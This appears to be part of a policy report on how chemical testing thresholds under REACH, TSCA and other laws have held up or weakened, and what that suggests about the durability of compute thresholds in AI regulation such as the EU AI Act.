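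EPA has issued far fewer test orders than it planned. Its 2021 strategy named 24 PFAS for a first round of tests, each chosen to represent a wider group, and it issued the first order in June 2022. In 2024 EPA projected about 14 orders a year, roughly ten of them for PFAS. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that EPA has issued orders for only a handful of PFAS, two of which were not on the original list, and that it issued no new orders at all in 2025.

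According to Beveridge & Diamond, EPA issued its last order in October 2024, three months after the Vinyl Institute ruling, so the ruling cannot fully explain the halt. The change of administration in January 2025 may have contributed. The firm thinks EPA is unlikely to issue orders for the five chemicals it made high priorities in December 2024 until it receives the studies that companies already hold on them. EPA has extended the deadline for those studies to 2027.

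## Have chemical volume thresholds lasted, and is that a guide for AI?

Neither the EU nor the United States has repealed its main chemical testing law, and the EU's, REACH, still applies from one tonne a year, as it did when adopted in 2006. But volume thresholds have weakened in less visible ways. European lawmakers cut the data requirements for small volumes before they passed REACH, South Korea later raised its threshold for new substances tenfold, and Britain has twice postponed its registration deadlines. Compute thresholds have the same legal form, but AI lacks some of the conditions that protected REACH.

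### Four ways to weaken a threshold

A rule is politically durable if it keeps its scope, content and enforcement after the politics that produced it have changed. Under REACH, for example, a company that sells 10 tonnes of a substance a year must normally supply a 28-day toxicity study. A government that disliked this rule could:

- repeal it, so that no company has to supply the study
- raise the threshold to, say, 50 tonnes, which would release every company selling between 10 and 50
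- thin the duty, for instance by accepting a computer prediction in place of the study
- leave the text alone and stop checking the dossiers

A repeal or a higher threshold is easy to see in the text of a law. Reduced requirements may be hard to spot in a technical annex, and weak enforcement doesn't change the text at all, so a law can look durable while few companies do what it was meant to require. TSCA, for instance, has been in force for half a century but has led to few required tests. Postponing a deadline acts as a temporary repeal, and is easier for a government to defend.

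### The making of REACH, 2001 to 2006

The European Commission set out its plan for REACH in a 2001 White Paper. *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance* (Pasquier, 2022) uses official records, press reports and interviews to reconstruct the fight that followed. Pasquier had worked as a lawyer for a chemical company, and his account is strongest on how large companies saw the law.

Industry objected to the plan's cost much more than to its principle. At a conference in April 2001, no participant seems to have disputed that companies should have to show their products were safe or lose access to the market. Industry representatives accepted registration but wanted 15 years to complete the programme instead of 10. They also opposed a separate authorisation step that would require companies to get permission for each use of the most dangerous substances.

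In 2003 the Commission put a draft of REACH online for comment and received more than 6,000 responses, 42% of them from companies and trade associations. Many warned that it would make Europe less competitive and hit small firms hardest. Before sending the draft to the Parliament and the Council that October, the Commission shortened the chemical safety reports, dropped separate registration for polymers and reduced the paperwork for substances made in quantities of 1 to 10 tonnes. Commissioner Olli Rehn later said the changes had saved the chemical industry about 80% of the expected direct costs, or more than €10 billion. On those figures, about €2.5 billion in direct costs remained.

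The low-volume duties came under attack again in Parliament. In 2005 its Environment Committee agreed to lighter data requirements for substances between 1 and 10 tonnes, while the Internal Market Committee wanted them for everything up to 100 tonnes. Both could draw on a study by the accounting firm KPMG, which found limited evidence that companies would withdraw high-volume substances from the European market but suggested that REACH might make some low-volume ones less profitable. A fixed testing bill takes a larger share of the earnings from 5 tonnes than from 5,000, which made the requirements for the lowest tonnage band the hardest to defend.

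At the end of 2005, Angela Merkel, who was about to become German chancellor, asked the British prime minister, Tony Blair, to delay a vote in the Council, which Britain was chairing. The French president, Jacques Chirac, supported her. German trade unions and companies feared for industrial jobs. The Council then rejected Parliament's proposal that every authorisation expire after five years, but kept the registration system.

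The United States ran the most aggressive campaign against REACH. In January 2002, American officials met at the offices of the American Chemistry Council to plan their opposition. Secretary of State Colin Powell sent a cable to American embassies in every EU member state and 35 other countries, warning that REACH could cost American producers "tens of billions of dollars in lost exports". His department urged exporting countries such as Brazil, India and Japan to oppose it too, and 14 countries issued a joint statement asking for a narrower system.

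The trade association told its members that the campaign had won significant concessions. Pasquier found that Europeans widely thought the campaign had backfired and may have made their leaders more determined. The United States complained repeatedly in a World Trade Organization committee but never brought a formal case. By 2004 the other countries on that committee were mostly asking for specific changes. Singapore, speaking for its South-East Asian neighbours, wanted the EU to state that companies need to test each substance only once, and the EU strengthened the rules on sharing data.

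Parliament passed the final compromise on 13 December 2006 by 529 votes to 98, with the support of the three largest political groups. After five years of opposition, it still required universal registration and kept the burden of proof on companies. Most of the changes that weakened it reduced the duties for low-volume substances and polymers, where the cost per tonne was highest or the number of substances largest.

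### The revision promised in 2020

In its Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability of October 2020, the Commission promised to fill some of these gaps by asking for more data on low-volume substances and bringing polymers into the system. EEB, a federation of environmental groups, also lists a possible extension of the data duties to substances below one tonne a year in *Cefic Asks Included in Commission's Proposals Shared During CARACAL 54 Meeting* (2025).

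The British Chemical Industries Association understood that companies might have to notify all polymers and then register selected ones, preferably in groups. Cefic, the European industry's main association, objected in *Action 5 Avoid additional requirements for polymers develop a holistic strategy first* (2025) that the market has a few hundred thousand polymers. That is at least ten times the rough estimate, given earlier, of 20,000 registered substances. Cefic added that EU rules on classification and labelling already cover the hazards of polymers. Those rules help when somebody knows the hazard, but they don't make companies produce the full set of data that registration requires.

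The Commission postponed its proposal several times. In July 2025 it still intended to publish it by the end of the year, according to The National Law Review's *Publication EU action plan chemicals and simplification package* (2025). On 26 September the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality-control panel, rejected the first version. In October the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told ministers she had no timetable, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*.

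By then the purpose of the revision had changed, as the Commission's priorities shifted from the environment to industrial competitiveness (Weizman 2026, *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules*). Environmental groups therefore had reason to fear the revision they had once wanted. Julian Schenten of the environmental law group ClientEarth saw a significant risk that a full revision would dismantle REACH (quoted in Digi24, *Comisia Europeană vrea să modifice legislația europeană privind siguranța chimicalelor eludând Parlamentul*). Politicians close to industry feared years of uncertainty. Dennis Radtke, a German member of the largest centre-right group, thought it best not to touch the law.

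Roswall announced on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not reopen REACH, saying that companies needed "certainty and predictability" (Ranger 2026, *REACH regulation*). Germany's chemical industry association welcomed the decision and praised REACH as one of the strictest chemical laws in the world. The industry had tried to scale back the law in 2003 and now defended it against change, although the change it feared most was probably an extension.

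Lobbying was heavy and came mostly from industry. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory of 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society. The same group put the declared lobbying budget of large chemical companies and their associations at about €46.5 million a year, around 60% more than in 2020, according to El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026). As the newspaper points out, this does not prove that lobbying determined the decision. The Scrutiny Board's negative opinion and pressure from member states, especially Germany, also counted against the revision.

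The Commission can still change REACH's technical annexes through a committee of member-state representatives, without a new legislative procedure. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) concludes that polymer registration is no longer under consideration, but that the Commission could still raise the data requirements for low tonnages through the annexes. Such changes can make the law much stricter. For example, one that took effect in 2022 requires additional animal tests when cell-based tests give a positive result or a substance raises a specific concern.

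In August 2026 the Commission's environment department highlighted research on an extra safety margin for people's exposure to several chemicals at once. The National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* found it unclear which annex changes, if any, the Commission would pursue. The Commission has been more definite about enforcement. CDX's *No REACH Revision for Now* (2026) reports plans for better EU border controls and closer market surveillance.

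The EU did relax related laws. In November 2026 ministers approved a package on the labelling of chemicals, cosmetics and fertilisers that postpones the revised labelling rules from 2028 to 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*. The compromise also limits the extended REACH-related registration requirements for substances in EU-certified fertilisers to certain particularly hazardous ones, as Mondaq's *EU:s kemikalieomnibus närmar sig mållinjen* explains.

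### Thresholds in other countries

South Korea modelled its chemical registration law on the EU's REACH but set a lower threshold for new substances, 0.1 tonnes a year. In January 2025 it raised the threshold to 1 tonne, the same as in REACH. Companies below the threshold must still notify the authorities but do not need a full registration. A company that plans to sell 0.5 tonnes of a new solvent a year therefore has to supply much less data than it would have in 2024. This is the clearest recorded case of a raised threshold, and it suggests that a country with stricter rules than its trading partners will find it hard to keep them.

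Britain copied REACH into its own law when it left the EU, with the same tonnage bands. It originally gave companies until October 2023, 2025 and 2027 to submit full data, depending on the volume and hazard of the substance, and later moved these dates to 2026, 2028 and 2030. Ranger reports that in December 2025 the government confirmed it would move them again, to 2029, 2030 and 2031. The first deadline is now six years later than originally planned. The law still requires the data, but companies can keep selling before they submit it.

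Australia largely abandoned volume as the main criterion in July 2020. Companies now assign each chemical they plan to make or import to a risk category, based on its hazards and how much people and the environment will be exposed to it. The lowest-risk chemicals need little or no notice to the regulator, while the highest-risk ones need an assessment before they enter the market. Volume still matters as one sign of exposure. The change could make testing better targeted, since small quantities of very toxic chemicals are no longer treated the same as small quantities of harmless ones. But a company must know something about a chemical's hazards before it can choose the category, a circularity that volume thresholds avoid.

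US reform proposals in 2025 and 2026 mainly concern how quickly and strictly EPA reviews chemicals. House Republicans published a draft bill to amend TSCA in January 2026. None of the main proposals would repeal TSCA, and faster approval of new chemicals would not address older ones that nobody has tested.

American enforcement also depends on companies reporting their volumes. In November 2026 EPA announced a settlement with Colgate-Palmolive, which had failed to report large chemical imports. The National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) notes that EPA had found the violations during an inspection in March 2023, more than three and a half years earlier.

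The table sorts these changes.

| Law | What weakened | What held or became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| EU: REACH | Thinner duties for 1 to 10 tonnes and for polymers, before adoption; weak enforcement | One-tonne threshold; extra tests since 2022; higher target for compliance checks since 2019 |
| US: TSCA | Exemption for low-volume new chemicals raised from 1 to 10 tonnes in 1995; few tests required | EPA's power to order tests, widened in 2016 |
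| South Korea | Threshold for new substances raised from 0.1 to 1 tonne | Registration from 1 tonne |
| UK: UK REACH | Deadlines postponed twice | Tonnage bands copied from the EU |
| Australia | Volume no longer the main criterion | Assessment of the highest-risk chemicals before they enter the market |

### Animal welfare as a separate objection

Some people oppose chemical testing because it uses animals, however little it costs. Their demands shaped REACH from the start. Members of the European Parliament proposed requiring companies to use non-animal methods wherever they existed and to file one dossier per substance so that nobody would repeat a test. In the United States, animal welfare groups won similar changes to the High Production Volume Challenge.

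This objection has since grown stronger. In 2021 the European Parliament called for an EU-wide plan to speed up the move away from animal experiments. A citizens' initiative in 2023 led the Commission to promise a roadmap for phasing out animal tests in chemical safety assessment. Australia stopped accepting new animal test data for chemicals used only in cosmetics when its new scheme began in 2020.

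A regulator concerned about the cost of testing would most obviously raise the threshold or drop a requirement, but one concerned about animal welfare can keep the threshold and the requirement and accept evidence from cell cultures, computer models or similar substances. These methods might also make testing cheaper, which would remove one reason for exempting small volumes. Stoykova, who wants REACH to rely less on animals, argues for changing the methods without arguing that companies should know less about their products.

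Objections about the burden on companies and about animal testing often reinforce each other. Cefic raises both in its paper against polymer registration. The animal-testing argument is convenient for an industry that wants to avoid registration anyway, but it has merit, because registering even a small share of several hundred thousand polymers could involve many animals. It is a weaker argument against requiring better data for the lowest tonnage band, where only one of the standard tests uses live vertebrates. A report in the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen lists both wider registration of low-volume chemicals and the phase-out of animal tests among the aims people had for the revision. Regulators can achieve both only if they accept substitutes for animal tests, and ECHA has been slow to accept them.

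### Why REACH has survived

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik (2008) studied what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. He found that a reform lasts when it changes the institutions and interests around it, so that powerful groups come to depend on it. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and the airlines built their businesses around the new rules. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes but left the lobbies and congressional committees intact, and the loopholes gradually returned.

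REACH created interests of this kind through its data-sharing rules. Companies that owned existing studies sold the right to cite them to others registering the same substance. Pasquier reports that some large producers offset a significant share of their costs this way. Suppose a lead company has paid €900,000 for studies of a solvent and is to split the cost equally with eight others. It would recover €800,000 from them. If the EU repealed REACH before they paid, the lead would bear the whole cost and its competitors would sell the same solvent for less. Consultants and in-house specialists also built careers on the system.

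British experience offers a rough test of this explanation. British companies had already paid to register under the EU's law, but many would have to pay again for the right to use the same studies in Britain. The government postponed the British deadlines twice, which would be surprising if industry had simply come to favour strict rules. The resistance to polymer registration also fits the pattern that companies defend duties they have already paid for and oppose new ones.

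Large firms also gain when a rule binds their competitors. Pasquier found that larger companies were more likely to support REACH. His industry contacts often valued clear, stable rules and long notice more than low costs, because a company can plan for an expense that its rivals must also bear. This motive depends on enforcement, since European producers lose by complying if importers can ignore the law. This helps explain why industry and the Commission agreed on better border controls when they agreed on little else.

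Access to the European market brought in foreign companies. Pasquier names four conditions for the EU's success:

1. The European market was large.
2. The EU could exclude products that companies had not registered.
3. Leaving the market was costly, and it was hard to run separate product lines for different regions.
4. European leaders had a political strategy for answering their critics.

He argues that REACH then influenced laws elsewhere, including the 2016 reform of TSCA, though a single case can't show that all four conditions were necessary.

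A permanent agency also helped. ECHA guided companies, maintained the database and responded to critics of the system. European Parliament's *Committee on the Environment, Climate and Food Safety* (2026) reports that the committee voted in April 2026 on a separate law to strengthen the agency's governance and finances. Council of the EU's *Regulation on the European Chemicals Agency* (2026) would amend REACH for this purpose without reopening the registration system. But an agency can keep a programme going without having the powers or money to make it work. EPA is also permanent, and its existence did not produce much testing under TSCA.

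None of these explanations fully accounts for 2026, when REACH survived mainly because each side feared what the other would do to it. Deadlock protects effectively against repeal, but it also preserves the exemptions, so the polymers that lawmakers left out in 2003 are still exempt.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The two kinds of threshold differ in ways that affect how long they are likely to last.

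| | Tonnage | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Stands for | Exposure | Capability, and so possible hazard |
| Can the figure fall? | Yes, a company can sell less next year | No, the total only grows |
| Effect of a fixed threshold over time | No built-in trend | Covers more models every year |
| Tests | Mostly standard methods | Largely the developer's choice |
| Who complies | Thousands of companies | 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 |

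REACH's thresholds could stay where they were because a tonne of solvent is the same amount in 2026 as in 2007. As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold covers companies that lawmakers did not have in mind when they chose it, and each of them has a reason to oppose it. REACH also covered more companies over time, but they knew the deadlines years in advance and the expansion ended in 2018, whereas the expansion under a compute threshold has no set end.

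Raising the threshold therefore means different things for chemicals and AI. When South Korea raised its threshold from 0.1 to 1 tonne, it gave up data it would otherwise have received. If the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, it might give up data or just restore the law's original focus on the most advanced models. Leaving the threshold alone can also weaken the law, because the same officials have to oversee more models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will rise from 77 at the end of 2026 to 165 at the end of 2028. If the AI Office's safety team stayed at 38 people over that period, the number of staff per model would fall by more than half.

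Sunk costs will probably protect AI rules less than they protect chemical rules. A toxicity study of a solvent stays useful for decades, and every company that sells the solvent can use it. An evaluation of an AI model loses most of its value when the developer replaces the model, and a competitor can't use it for a different model. The European Code of Practice's exemption from outside testing for similarly safe models works a little like read-across for chemicals, but it creates no market in test results. The developer's evaluation staff, procedures and published framework do last, but a company might keep those without a law.

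Standard tests explain much of REACH's stability, because companies can price them and officials can tell whether a company has done them. But standardisation can also keep flawed tests in use. Regulators adopted many animal tests after the drug disasters of the twentieth century, and Stoykova argues that these became the reference for all later methods without being thoroughly validated themselves. She cites work in which six of the most common animal tests gave different results when repeated. A law that fixed today's AI benchmarks in an annex might preserve them long after models had become too capable for them. A law that leaves the choice of tests to developers avoids this problem but gives a hostile or overworked regulator more room to accept weak tests.

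There are so few AI developers that a regulator can know each of them, which was never possible under REACH, with its tens of thousands of registrations. But a dozen companies can organise against a rule more easily than thousands can, and no broad group of smaller firms has already paid to comply. The American state laws don't impose their full duties on smaller developers, so large developers can't count on these laws to give smaller rivals the same costs. Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows that a large developer may back such a law anyway, at least when it requires little beyond what the company already does.

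Europe's position is also weaker in AI than it was in chemicals. In 2006 the EU had some of the world's largest chemical companies, and they had to meet its rules at home whatever foreign producers did. Mistral is the only EU-based developer on Epoch AI's list of models above the European threshold. American companies can withhold a model from Europe more easily than a chemical producer can run a separate product line. The US government's campaign against REACH failed, but the EU then had a large domestic industry that could tolerate the law.

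The closest parallel in AI to the animal welfare objection is that a test can itself do harm, as the break-ins of July 2026 illustrated. As with animal testing, the remedy could be a safer method instead of fewer tests. But a company that wanted to avoid testing could still cite this danger to argue against it, much as Cefic cites animal welfare.

Published comparisons between AI and other regulated products have mostly focused on medicines, which companies can't sell until a regulator approves them. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, the AI Now Institute (2024) treats the FDA, the American drug regulator, as a useful example of how a law can make companies produce information about their products. In *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) doubt that a simple copy of drug approval would suit the most advanced models, because the product is hard to define, the possible harms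 are deeply uncertain, and many different actors develop and use a model.

REACH registration is closer to the AI Act than drug approval is, because both REACH and the AI Act let products go on sale without an official finding of safety. Carpenter and Ezell's point about uncertain harms is therefore weaker here, since a duty to look for risks can start before anyone knows how to judge them. Their point about defining the product still applies, because fine-tuning or new tools can change a model after its developer has tested it, whereas a solvent remains the same molecule whoever sells it.

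The American AI order of 2023 fits Patashnik's account. President Trump revoked it after 15 months, before companies had invested much in complying and before any agency had developed to administer it. The EU's rules have a better start, since they are in a statute and developers have begun to build procedures for them. But the office that supervises them is inside the Commission, is less independent than ECHA, and has had its powers for only months. At the same age, REACH had not yet had its first registration deadline.

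REACH can survive a long deadlock because its thresholds still work without revision. The compute threshold needs revising every few years, and each revision gives opponents a chance to weaken it. Delegated acts reduce this risk because the Commission can change the figure without reopening debate on the duties in Article 55. But a Commission under pressure could use the same power to raise the threshold above most of the models it was meant to cover.
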